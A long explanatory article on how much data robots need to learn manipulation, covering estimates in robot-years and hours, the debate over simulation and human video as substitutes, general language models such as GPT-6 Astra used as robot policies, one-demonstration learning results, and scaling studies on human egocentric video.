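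That is close to Goldberg's number, but the agreement is largely an accident of the chosen values. According to the newsletter, a model turns each image into at least hundreds of tokens. If 100 of them carried useful information, the 6,340 years would fall to 63. Nobody has measured how many do, and the number probably varies with what the robot is doing. For example, a robot may learn much more from the tenth of a second in which a plug slides into its socket than from ten seconds of moving its arm through empty air.

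The newsletter then reduces the 70,000 robot-years in three steps. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years to collect the data. Adding ten years of simulation for each year of robot data lowers that to seven years, and adding ten years of human video lowers it to 0.7. The first reduction is uncontroversial, since 1,000 robots collect 1,000 times as much data as one. The other two assume that simulated and human hours can replace robot hours and that their benefits multiply. The newsletter includes the caveat that this could fail if the hard part is the physical interaction between the gripper and the object. Goldberg believes that it is, which is also why he distrusts simulation for manipulation. If he is right, the fleet would need closer to 70 years than 0.7.

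### How much a robot needs to learn

Robots may not need as much data as language models did, since people learn from far less. The Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a person hears and sees about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading language model is trained on tens or hundreds of trillions. A person can also learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. If a robot could learn as efficiently as its operator, the existing datasets would be more than large enough.

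However, the operator already has years of physical experience. A 20-year-old has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours, about the length of *Egocentric-100K*, and has spent that time acting as well as watching, with a full sense of touch. This still suggests that manual skill does not inherently require 100,000 years of data. A robot might not be able to learn as much from 117,000 hours of film, because film lacks touch and current learning methods extract less from each hour.

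Robot models don't start from zero either, since a vision-language-action model has already been trained on the text and images that Goldberg counts. A fairer estimate would include only the additional data it needs to act. Physical Intelligence's results on Holson's tasks, which depended on robot pretraining, suggest that this amount is substantial but far less than 100,000 years. Dwarkesh Patel noted in his September 2025 interview with co-founder Sergey Levine that the company was only about a year old, so it cannot have collected more than a tiny fraction of Goldberg's total.

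The company's robots were still unreliable, and making them reliable could require far more data. Holson's rule of thumb is that each step toward more variety takes ten times as much data. If that applied to a whole training set, five steps would turn π0's 10,000 hours into a billion hours, or 114,000 years. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows how a developer could need very little data for a good demonstration and a nearly impossible amount for a robot that works in any home.

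Pretraining may also reduce the amount of data a robot needs to learn each new task. Generalist reports that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, which Generalist published in August 2026, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks after the model was shown a single demonstration of each, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. If results like these hold up on harder tasks, a developer could build one large dataset and then need only a little robot data for each job. These results do not show how large that dataset must be for a robot to reach the success rate of 99% or more that many jobs require.

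### Rates of collection

Goldberg's date of 100,000 years from now also assumes that developers will keep collecting data at the same rate, an assumption he presumably chose to make the problem vivid. If they recorded one year of data this year and doubled the yearly amount every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the 17th year. Human recordings have grown much faster than that for short periods. Labellerr reports that Build AI's releases went from 10,000 hours in November 2025 to a million the following April. Robot recordings are unlikely to grow that fast because collecting them requires robots.

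It Can Think, however, counts more than four million industrial robot arms working in factories in 2023. Running day and night, they would accumulate 100,000 years of operation in about nine days. Their owners save little of this data, and Goldberg explains that most of it would not help much because welding and painting robots repeat the same movements on the same parts. The shortage is therefore more of varied robot hours than of total hours. Varied hours are harder to count, and a total in years does not measure them.

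### Million-hour targets

Chinese companies have been having the same argument, measuring the data in hours. Huxiu's *拆解具身的100万小时* (roughly "Taking apart embodied AI's million hours", August 2026) reported on a closed meeting where four specialists discussed it. Peng Pai, a co-founder of the street-cleaning robot operator COWAROBOT, said that no verifiable estimate exists. Companies talk of needing 100,000 hours, a million or even 100 million. Many of these figures are based on past experience or on converting language models' token counts into robot hours, and they are also hard to refute because the industry has not reached that stage.

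Peng's criticism applies equally to Goldberg's number, which comes from the same kind of conversion. Some of the million-hour targets are becoming testable, at least for human video, because several organizations have collections of that size. If a developer trains on a million hours and still gets an unreliable robot, then a million hours of that data is not enough with that method. No comparable test exists for robot recordings.

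Zheng Yujing, chief technology officer of the data-infrastructure company coScene, thought that manipulation with vision-language-action models might need at least 100,000 to one million hours of data. This is 11 to 114 years, roughly 900 to 9,000 times less than Goldberg's yardstick. Huxiu gives no calculation for the estimate, so it is best read as one practitioner's judgment.

The panel spent more time on what an hour of data contains. Peng said that a robot could drive 100 km along an empty road and learn almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a busy market junction might reveal that its cameras and laser scanner classify soft obstacles differently. Lian He of Lightwheel, which supplies simulation and other training data, said that an experienced worker who records for eight to ten hours gets usable video from only a third to a half of that time. Setup, faulty equipment and botched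 movements take up the rest. On those figures, a million hours of raw recording could yield only 330,000 to 500,000 usable hours, so totals from different companies are comparable only if they count hours at the same stage of cleaning.

Lian also said that customers' needs differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000, depending on whether they want one task done or a model that can do anything. Raising a success rate from 60% to 99.9% requires data on many difficult cases, which routine recording seldom captures. Guo Junliang, who leads pretraining at the robot company Spirit AI, proposed judging a dataset by how much new data the robot needs when it enters another factory. He argued that a bigger pretraining set has little commercial value if each site requires another large collection. For a buyer, this is a better measure than hours of data, but it doesn't give a developer a target in advance. Under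 Peng's rule, a company has enough data for a given setting once the next batch would cost more than it adds to the business.

### Getting robots into paid work

Goldberg's proposal follows from his complaint about industrial robots. Useful data has to come from robots that handle varied objects. General-purpose robots would supply it, but they do not exist yet. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in comments to Understanding AI. Robots need data before they can do useful work, but the cheapest way to gather that data is to have robots do useful work.

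Goldberg would start with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same. There, what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which divides the problem into modules, can make up for what the model has not yet learned. In a package sorter, a learned model might pick a spot to grasp, a geometric calculation would convert that spot into joint angles, and a motion planner would find a path that avoids the walls of the bin. Engineers can test and repair each module separately, and they can often guarantee how the geometric ones will behave. An end-to-end policy has no separate modules, so engineers cannot fix a failure by replacing the faulty one.

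Ambi is Goldberg's best example. Its machines have sorted more than 100 million packages in four years, or a little over 500 an hour across 22 years of combined operation. Goldberg writes that the machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person then helps. If "a few" means three, they succeed more than 99% of the time, far more often than Physical Intelligence's robots do on household tasks, though on a much narrower job. Three drops an hour would also add up to more than half a million over the 22 years. Those failures may be the most valuable part of the data, since the demonstrations used to train policies rarely include any.

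His other example is Waymo, whose robot taxis call on remote operators when they meet something unfamiliar. The cars collect driving data that helps improve skills such as merging on highways. Goldberg knows how Ambi builds its system, but he says he has only been told that Waymo combines learning with conventional engineering. In what he calls a data flywheel, working robots collect data, the data improves the robots, and better robots can take on related work that yields new kinds of data.

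According to The Robot Report, a companion article in the same journal by roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich covers the debate over whether data will solve robotics. One side would collect more data to train humanoids, and the other would rely on conventional engineering. Goldberg takes a position between the two. He wants to use conventional engineering now because it will produce the data, and he expects learned models to overtake it later.

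The engineering also shapes the data. When a motion planner chooses the robot's path, the recording shows the planner's movements, and a policy that imitates the recording learns to move the same way. If a sorting robot never pushes a package against a wall to turn it, the policy has no examples of that technique to learn from. The robot could learn other ways of moving through trial and error, but a company paid to sort packages has little reason to let its robots experiment.

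### Levine's case against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, also thinks robots must learn from robot data, but for a different reason. His 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* considers three common substitutes: simulation, handheld grippers and video of people. He compares substitute data to a spork, a compromise that works poorly as both a spoon and a fork. His objection would apply even if the substitute data were free and unlimited.

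Developers who use a substitute for robot data have to decide how it corresponds to the robot, for example which gripper movement matches a pinch between thumb and forefinger. The model can then benefit only from behavior that the substitute can show, that the robot can carry out, and that looks similar enough in both for the model to treat them alike. A more capable model can better distinguish the two, so it learns separate behaviors for human hands and robot grippers, and less carries over. Developers can try to hide the differences, for example by editing the human hand out of the image, but this may also hide details the robot needs and so weaken the model. Levine therefore accepts substitutes as a supplement to robot data but not as a replacement.

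If Levine is right, larger models should gain less from human video relative to robot data, unless developers disguise the video to look like robot data. Researchers can test this prediction. There is a reason to expect the opposite, because a model that can tell a human hand from a gripper may still learn from both that a mug can be lifted by its handle. One of the essay's readers compared this to language models, which can tell French from English and still use what they learned in one language when answering in the other.

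Other readers challenged Levine on how much real data a robot needs. One used his tennis comparison to point out that a player can build most of their skill in drills before facing real opponents. On that view, substitutes could supply most of the training hours as long as robot data came last. Levine's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns what substitutes can do alone. He replied that many readers had found the essay obvious, about half thinking it obviously right and the other half obviously wrong.

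A more awkward objection for humanoid makers is that most robot data comes from two-jawed grippers. A reader argued that a five-fingered robot hand is less like a gripper than like a human hand, which would make gripper data a worse substitute than human data. Levine's reasoning seems to support this, since it favors data from the machine that will do the work. For a company building many-fingered hands, that means data from those hands, and the datasets in the table contain little or none. Physical Intelligence mostly avoids this problem by using grippers.

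Like Goldberg, Levine expects deployment to supply much of the missing data. In an interview with the podcast Automated, he argued that progress now depends on collecting the right experience and on systems that improve as they work. He described useful experience with a term from child psychology, the "zone of proximal development", which means the range of things a learner can almost do. A robot learns little from packages it always picks up or from tasks it has no chance of completing. This agrees with Peng's plastic bag example, and it suggests that each hour of data from deployed robots will become less useful as the robots master their jobs, unless their owners give them harder ones.

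### From packages to fingers

Whether Goldberg's flywheel could ever produce a dexterous robot depends on how well data from the robots' first jobs transfers to new tasks. He reports one success, in which Ambi used its sorting data to help its machines learn to stack packages, which he describes as a very different skill. Stacking requires a robot to plan where each box goes and to set it down without toppling the pile. But it involves the same kinds of objects and similar machines, so most of what the model had learned about packages still applied.

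Some of that knowledge should also help a robot with hands. A model trained on millions of packages would learn to pick one object out of a heap, judge its shape from a partial view and guess which surfaces will bend. But the robot also has to learn where to place each finger, how hard to press and what to do when the object starts to turn. Warehouse machines commonly lift packages with suction cups, and no amount of suction-cup data will include two fingers sharing a load or an object rolling from one fingertip to the next.

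Waymo's data is even less like manipulation data, because its taxis are meant to touch nothing but the road. Waymo's success supports Goldberg's claim that a company can combine learning with engineering and collect data at scale, but not the claim that the data will lead to robots that can manipulate objects.

Goldberg argues that robots should expand into neighboring skills one at a time. For hands, the path might run from sorting packages to packing mixed groceries, then to assembling kits of small parts, with fingers replacing suction when the objects require it. Each job would have to pay for itself with the robots available at the time. The switch to fingers is the doubtful step, because suction cups and simple grippers are cheaper and more reliable, and a customer who wants boxes moved has no reason to pay for a hand. Before taking that step, a company could test the value of its existing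 data by training two policies for the same robot hand on the same demonstrations, one starting from a model pretrained on sorting data and the other from a model without it. It would then count how many demonstrations each needs to reach the same success rate on a task such as turning a small box within the hand. Goldberg does not report such a comparison for Ambi's 22 years of data.

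## The case that language and video pretraining can replace most robot data

Goldberg would rely on conventional engineering for robots until learned models catch up. Some researchers expect that to happen soon, because general models already learn so much from text, images and video that a robot may need little data of its own. They draw on Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which Brooks answered. Sutton's examples of general methods overtaking hand-built ones came from chess, Go, speech and vision.

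### Following language models

Kyle Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, an essay from November 2026, applies the lesson to robots. Vedder divides the recent history of language models into three stages. Until 2023, developers kept training models to predict the next token, using more and more text from the web. This worked because almost every new page contained something unfamiliar. Over the next year or so, they chose the text more carefully and paid people to write expert examples. Since 2024, they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct results.

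Vedder places robot learning somewhere between the first two stages. He calls the field "science rich and data poor," because researchers know from language models that scale and data quality matter, but they lack the recordings.

He also doubts that imitation can produce a reliable robot. A model that learns to reproduce examples guesses even when it has no good basis for doing so, and because it only observes, it need not learn which actions cause which results. Developers can repair a policy by having people correct it where it goes wrong, but Vedder considers it unworkable to do this for every new task. He writes that imitation followed by fine-tuning "will not be enough", and he would add practice in simulation.

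Sutton's lesson is about methods and doesn't require the data to come from text or video. A company that trained a plain transformer on ten million hours of recorded robot work would be following it. The claim that robots can do without most of that data needs the further premise that skill at other tasks carries over to handling objects.

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, comes close to stating that premise by suggesting that robots may improve as "a natural dividend of increased intelligence" in general models. The newsletter describes a set of robot tasks that took people 181 minutes with a model's help. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed all but one by itself in less than ten minutes. The exception was moving a ball back to its starting position after hitting it, which the people also found difficult.

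### Turning a language model into a robot policy

Google's SayCan, released in April 2022, used a language model only to plan. According to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), SayCan's model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with fetching a rag, but other software had to move the robot. PaLM-E, which followed in March 2023, could also interpret images, but it still gave commands in English, which a smaller model converted into movements. As Lee explains, the RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained the large one to produce the movements itself.

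The construction has four steps:

1. **Start with a vision-language model.** It has already learned from web data to recognize objects and follow instructions.
2. **Write actions as tokens.** A program divides the range of each movement into 256 levels and replaces a measured value x with the number of the nearest level, k = round(255 × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)). If the range is one meter, neighboring levels are about 4 mm apart.
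3. **Train on web and robot data together.** Some examples pair a photograph with a question and answer, and others pair a camera image and an instruction with the operator's action. The model learns to predict the next token in both, and the web examples help it retain what it already knew.
4. **Post-train on the robot's job.** The developer continues training on recordings from the same robot, and often of the same task.

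Tokens are convenient, but a large model produces them slowly. The largest version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's π0 instead combines a vision-language model with a separate action module that, as Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, note, uses a method called flow matching. In training, a program blends a demonstrated series of actions a with random noise ε:

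xₛ = s·a + (1 − s)·ε, where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real actions).

The module v receives the blend xₛ, the value of s and the observation o, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the actions by minimizing ‖v(xₛ, s, o) − (a − ε)‖². To control the robot, it starts from fresh noise and makes a few small updates in the predicted direction, which produces a chunk of smooth movements at once. The values are continuous, so the movements are no longer limited to 4 mm steps.

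RT-2 gave the first strong evidence that web knowledge carries over to robots. Google reported that it succeeded in 62% of trials in situations missing from its robot data, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. RT-1 had only 35 million parameters and RT-2 had billions, so size may explain part of the gain. A test in which RT-2 moved a can to a picture of Taylor Swift is easier to interpret. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, said the robot data had never included her, so the model must have learned who she was from the web. But operators had demonstrated that kind of movement many times.

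Post-training still matters a lot. ETHRC's *GR00T N1.6* tested an NVIDIA vision-language-action model on picking up a Coke can with a simulated Google robot. The pretrained model failed all 20 trials, and a version fine-tuned on recordings from that type of robot succeeded in all 20. Developers are trying to make this stage unnecessary. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, is supposed to handle some tasks nobody taught it. But according to BusinessGhana, the company's paper refers only to "early signs" of generalization, and Levine would not estimate when such a system might be ready for use.

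### Astra's results

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on September 3, 2026. Earlier general-purpose models mostly gave robots high-level instructions, but Astra can specify the positions the gripper should move to. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes, and on its fifth attempt it painted an impressive picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Testers soon tried Astra on more ordinary tasks. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (roughly "Is the OpenAI of robotics OpenAI itself?", 2026) reports two tests of 20 trials each. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a group calling itself the Joint Research Team ran Astra on eight physical robots without demonstrations. A person supplied written information, such as joint limits and camera positions, and judged the results. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra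 as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robot company Galbot, compares Astra with π0.5, the successor to π0. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) covers simulated tasks that require a robot to remember what it has seen, for example by counting.

| Task | Setting | Astra alone | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | Robot arm | 19 of 20 | None | Huxiu |
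| Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | Robot arm | 2 of 20 | None | Huxiu |
| Pick up and place rigid objects | Physical robots | 17 of 18 | None | Joint Research Team |
| Fold cloth | One physical arm | 2 of 4 | None | Joint Research Team |
| Insert a plug | Three physical robots | 0 of 11 | None | Joint Research Team |
| Navigate and search | Physical mobile robot | 9 of 23 | None | Joint Research Team |
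| Mostly picking, placing and stacking (RoboLab) | Simulation | 49 of 50 | π0.5: 18 of 50 | Galbot |
| Two-armed tasks (part of RoboDojo) | Simulation | 13 of 50 | Astra with π0.5: 24 of 50 | Galbot |
| Memory tasks | Simulation | 737 of 800 | Best trained policy on the leaderboard: 60.8% | *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* |

Astra is good at moving rigid objects to the right place, but much worse when parts have to fit together. Some of the samples are small. For example, Astra failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate of up to about 24%. But the puzzle result supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues also found that Astra reliably handled basic picking and placing on physical robots, but failed some constrained tasks completely and had an overall success rate of 40% without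 demonstrations.

A general model can still be the better choice for a simple job. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a test that the data company Toloka ran on a physical two-armed robot. Astra selected and handled the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. Each attempt cost about $5.

The Joint Research Team also reports a much higher figure, 81.9% on RoboDojo, but it gave Astra more help. Before the tests, Astra turned successful robot demonstrations of most of the tasks into notes, reference movements and code to use later. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps, which roughly tripled its success rate. Extra attempts have almost no downside in simulation, but on the physical robots, a collision could trigger a protective stop that ended the trial, and motors overheated when a trial went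 on too long.

These results may already be out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later in the autumn, and Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published on November 23, reports that general language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot policies. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the top policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of tasks in November, up from 25% in August. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August, but the leading policy's odds of success on them then rose 21-fold. Most tasks on physical robots remain unsolved, according to Playground, but the October failures do not establish a limit on what language models can do.

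### What carries over from language

The Galbot comparisons help separate knowing what to do from being able to do it. In RoboLab, neither Astra nor π0.5 had training data for the test tasks. Astra won by a wide margin because most of these tasks depend on identifying the right object and putting it somewhere. In the RoboDojo tests, Astra sorted objects better alone than with π0.5 (100 out of 100 compared with 71). But it did far worse alone at building a tower (12 compared with 64) and putting bottles in a bin (36 compared with 100), even though the instructions for those two tasks are easy to understand.

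The difference is larger with five-fingered hands. Galbot tested them in simulation on ten tasks, giving partial credit for progress. Astra alone averaged 16.6 out of 100, and π0.5, fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations per task, averaged 44.2. Together they reached 61.6, with π0.5 supplying about 88% of the movements and Astra correcting the rest. Astra could redirect a hand toward an object that had moved, but when it had to form a grasp itself, it often pushed the object away while closing the fingers.

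This is good evidence that a general model can replace some robot data, especially the data a robot would otherwise need to recognize objects, follow instructions and recover from mistakes. It also suggests that finger movements still have to be learned from demonstrations. The ten tasks used a fairly modest total of 1,000 demonstrations, but π0.5 had already been trained on other robot data.

Astra's errors in judging distance partly explain its imprecision. Zhou and colleagues gave it camera images, along with the cameras' positions and settings, and asked it to estimate the distance to objects. In three examples, its average error was between 1.9 and 3.8 cm. That is often accurate enough to find a mug and start closing the gripper, but plugging something in requires accuracy to within a few millimeters. Giving Astra exact depth maps raised its success rate on four difficult simulated tasks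 from 47.5% to 67.5%, so poor distance estimates caused only some of its failures.

The same researchers tested Astra with force readings. On five simulated tasks that depend on contact, with 100 trials in each condition, it succeeded in 14% of trials using camera images alone. Adding raw images from touch sensors raised this to 30%, and adding the measured forces as written numbers raised it to 50%. When inserting an HDMI plug, for example, Astra could interpret a rise in force as a sign that something was blocking the plug, correct the position and continue. It had evidently learned a good deal about what forces mean, probably from text, but it still needed a sensor to measure them.

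When Astra had no direct reading of the load on a robot hand, the Joint Research Team saw the fingers stall repeatedly during attempts to grasp an object. The attempt ended only when the hand reached 62 °C, a limit Astra had set for itself. In simulation, Astra concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because its handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table.

Astra also responds too slowly for tasks such as keeping hold of a slipping cup. Galbot's simulated robot needed 250 commands from Astra to walk for 30 seconds, and each took an average of 39.86 seconds to compute. The computation took about 2.8 hours in total, and the simulator paused while it ran. When the Joint Research Team kept a simulated kitchen running while Astra computed, Astra chose the right action, turning off the burner under an egg, but the egg charred before the burner was off.

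Faster computing may fix some of this, but Williams found researchers divided on how much. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought that one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton pointed out that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need a smaller onboard model in case its internet connection failed.

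In one case, Astra also used general reasoning to make up for a gap in robot data. A gripper holding a flower blocked its own camera's view of the vase, so Astra moved the robot's other arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. Teleoperators usually watch the scene with their own eyes and have no reason to move a camera, so their recordings contain few examples of this for a robot to imitate.

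### What Astra's training included

When testers describe Astra as controlling robots without robot training, they often mean that nobody trained it on their task or their robot. Vedder says OpenAI pretrained Astra on egocentric video and teleoperated robot data, and he credits this for its ability to control robots. If he is right, Astra is poor evidence that language and video can replace physical interaction data. It would instead show that a developer can train a general model on such data once, and that users can then do simple tasks with it without collecting more.

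The best way to check his explanation would be to train two more versions of the model that differ only in training data, one without the robot recordings and one without either the recordings or the egocentric video, and test them and the original on the same robots. This would be expensive at Astra's size, but the same comparison with smaller models could show whether the robot recordings matter mainly for precise movements or also for simple picking and placing.

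In many demonstrations, Astra also uses movements that somebody else developed. HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, has Astra direct a humanoid through a library of skills. Engineers have to program each skill in such a library or train it on demonstrations or in simulation, and any count of the data the system needed should include that work. A high success rate would show that Astra can choose and combine skills well, but it would provide little evidence about whether language pretraining can produce them.

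The quality of the library makes a large difference. Ready-made skills help when they supply something the model cannot do. On one of the Joint Research Team's robots with five-fingered hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object on its own and succeeded in all three after a person wrote grasping routines for it. But ready-made skills can get in the way when they replace something the model does well. In Toropov's test, Astra succeeded only 25% of the time when it had to choose from predefined motions using text descriptions, but 90% of the time on a harder task when it controlled the arms from images.

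### Learning from one demonstration

GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a language model could perform a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Roboticists hope for the same from robot models. In August 2026, Generalist published one-demonstration results for its GEN-1.5 model. Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, wrote that researchers at several leading laboratories then called the model robotics' "GPT-3 moment".

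Skild AI, led by Deepak Pathak, reported a larger study the same month. *Introducing S1* describes a model that receives a video of a task and then carries it out. During training, the model's only instruction is a demonstration, which may show a different scene, viewpoint or body, so the model has to learn which parts matter. In one test, a person filmed one demonstration of potting a plant, a task Skild had not trained S1 on, and the robot started potting 11 minutes after filming began.

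Skild trained two versions of a model on the same data, one instructed by video and the other by language. On unfamiliar tasks, after 100,000 hours of training data, the video version completed 66% of steps and the language version completed 9%. On familiar tasks with only 1,000 hours of data, the language version did better, at 53% to 43%. Words may be enough to prompt a movement the model has already learned, but they are a poor way to explain a new one, such as flipping a pancake.

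The 66% is an average over individual steps, and people stepped in after failures so the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If each step had an independent 66% chance of success, the robot would finish a ten-step task without help about 1.6% of the time (0.66¹⁰). The true rate could be higher, since some tasks are easier than others at every step, but S1 probably completes whole tasks alone much less than 66% of the time. Skild also ran the tests on its own internal benchmarks.

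A video prompt does not remove the need for physical data either. Skild says it collects teleoperated recordings, data from handheld grippers, egocentric video and simulation because no single source is best on all three of cost, variety and similarity to the robot. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that a company that has already collected a large mixture of data can replace many demonstrations of a new task with one video.

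Astra gained less from video than S1 did. Zhou and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks with different kinds of demonstrations, running 50 trials per condition. It succeeded in 64% of trials both with no demonstration and with video frames alone. A written description of the steps raised the rate to 78%, and video frames combined with the robot's recorded movements raised it to 82%. In one task, the video helped Astra find the right bowl but not a way to reach it without hitting the cabinet. This fits Astra's other results, in which video and text helped it interpret the task and recorded actions helped it with the movement. S1 may do better with video because Skild trained it specifically to turn demonstrations into actions.

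Skild also measured how many ordinary demonstrations a single video could replace. The language version needed about 380 teleoperated demonstrations of a new task to match what S1 did after one video. With 2,000 demonstrations, it reached 86% and overtook S1. Skild expects the gap to shrink as it trains on more data, but for now a customer who needs the higher success rate still has to collect robot data for the job. Skild also cites research in which policies with no pretraining matched pretrained ones once they had enough recordings of the task. Pretraining therefore seems most valuable when a robot has to start a new job quickly, before its owner can record thousands of demonstrations.

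## How much human video improves robots, and how much robot data they still need

Skild trained S1 on human video, simulation and several kinds of robot recordings together, so S1's results do not show how much the human video contributed. In several 2026 studies, researchers measured that contribution more directly by training copies of one model on different amounts of human video, giving every copy the same robot demonstrations afterwards, and comparing how well the robots worked. More video helped in nearly all of these studies, but how much it helped depended on the tasks and on how the researchers turned video into training data. All of the studies still used robot data at some stage.

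### From film to training data

Most online video is of no use for training robots. In *ZEGO*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched public video sites with about 900,000 phrases describing manual tasks and found roughly 230 million candidate videos. After they removed narration, quick cuts and footage without working hands, about 0.54% of the material was left. At that yield, the 307 million hours that Goldberg attributes to YouTube would supply about 1.7 million usable hours. The real figure is probably lower, because his total covers everything on the site, while these searches targeted manual work.

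Developers then have to work out what the hands did. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, do this in four steps:

1. Software estimates how the camera moved and where 21 points on each hand were in every frame.
2. A program subtracts the camera's movement, so that a turn of the wearer's head does not look like a movement of the arm. It records how the wrist moved relative to where it started.
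3. An optimizer retargets the fingers. It looks for the joint angles of the robot hand that best reproduce the person's hand pose without exceeding the robot's joint limits.
4. The model learns to predict the wrist movements and joint angles from the image and a written instruction, as if they were robot commands.

In its simplest form, retargeting chooses the joint angles q that minimize

Σᵢ ‖pᵢ(q) − hᵢ‖²,

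where hᵢ is the position of point i on the human hand and pᵢ(q) is the matching point on the robot hand.

A two-jawed gripper needs only one number. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, measure the distance d between the thumb and index fingertips and convert it to an opening between 0 (closed) and 1 (open):

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed).

If a hand counts as closed at 1 cm and open at 11 cm, a 6 cm gap gives g = 0.5.

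Both conversions lose information about force. When a person squeezes a rigid cup, their fingers stop at its surface, so the retargeted pose does too. A robot that copies this pose would touch the cup but hardly press on it, because the pose lacks the extra closing command that a teleoperated recording keeps.

Latent actions avoid hand tracking. An encoder E receives a video frame oₜ and a later frame oₜ₊ₖ, and compresses the change between them into a short code:

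zₜ = E(oₜ, oₜ₊ₖ).

A decoder then reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Because the code is too short to hold a whole picture, training pushes it to describe what changed, such as a hand moving left and closing. The policy learns to predict these codes from human video, and a smaller set of robot recordings teaches it which commands produce which changes. *DreamDojo* (2026) uses latent actions in place of the action labels missing from 44,000 hours of egocentric video. A code may not describe the hand, because a shadow or a passing person also changes the picture.

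World-action models make further use of the video by predicting how the scene will change as well as which actions to take. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, argue that vision-language-action models cope well with new objects and instructions but struggle with unfamiliar physical motions. A world-action model usually starts from a video generator, which has already learned how things tend to move. Training then minimizes the sum of two errors,

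L = L_action + λ·L_video,

where λ sets how much the video prediction counts. Some designs skip the predicted video when the robot is working, which saves time.

### Which part of the video helps

In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of watching people and of copying their movements. They pretrained versions of a world-action model for five-fingered hands on up to 7,831 hours of human video, 346 hours of robot recordings and 77 hours of simulation. They then gave each version the same demonstrations of four tasks (tidying a table, dealing cards, preparing juice and picking up eggs) and tested it in 80 trials on a physical robot.

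| Pretraining data | Successes in 80 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No human video | 40 | 50.0% |
| Human video, no movement labels | 42 | 52.5% |
| Human video with arm movements | 45 | 56.3% |
| Human video with arm and finger movements | 52 | 65.0% |
| The same, without robot recordings | 51 | 63.8% |

Video alone added two successes, and the movement labels added ten more. Including 346 hours of robot recordings in pretraining changed the total by only one success. Any one of the differences in this table could be due to chance, but *Open-HumanWAM* reports the same pattern in a much larger set of simulated trials. With 1,000 hours of human video and no movement labels, the robot succeeded in 13.0% of trials against unfamiliar backgrounds. With movement labels for about half of the video, the rate rose to 34.8%.

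These results are evidence against the simple argument that robots can learn by predicting raw video, as language models learn by predicting raw text. Most of the gain came from hand-tracking data, which a program has to extract from the video before training.

Hand tracking can also limit how much human video helps. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compared it with latent actions on three tasks, with 20 trials each and the same robot data throughout. Without human video, the average success rate was 55%. With hand tracking, it was 58% after 1,000 hours of video, 75% after 3,000 and 55% after 5,000. With latent actions, it was 63%, 80% and 85% after the same amounts of video. On one task, involving a cup, the success rate with hand tracking went from 50% to 100% and then to 40%. A swing that large could come from an unlucky training run as easily as from a limit of hand tracking, and it would take repeated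 training runs to tell which.

Latent actions also seem to work alongside other data. *SALA* (2026) used them to pretrain a policy on up to 2,678 hours of human video, then trained it on 888 hours of teleoperation. Pretraining on more video reduced the policy's errors in predicting robot actions.

### The log-linear law

*EgoScale* is the study most often cited for a scaling law, a formula relating a model's error to the amount of training data. Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They tested how well each model predicted hand movements in 2,000 recordings it had not seen, and found that the error L followed

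L = a − b ln D,

where D is the amount of data. Multiplying D by ten always lowers the error by the same amount:

L(D) − L(10D) = b ln 10 ≈ 2.3b.

Their fit gives a = 0.024 and b = 0.003, so each tenfold increase in D lowers the error by about 0.007. D is probably in thousands of hours, although they describe it as a number of hours. If it were in hours, the formula would give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. With D in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

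The line accounts for 99.8% of the variation in error between the models (R² = 0.998), which is a very close fit, but there are only five models and the line has two adjustable numbers. The law also can't hold forever, because it reaches zero error at about three million hours, and nobody can predict another person's next movement perfectly.

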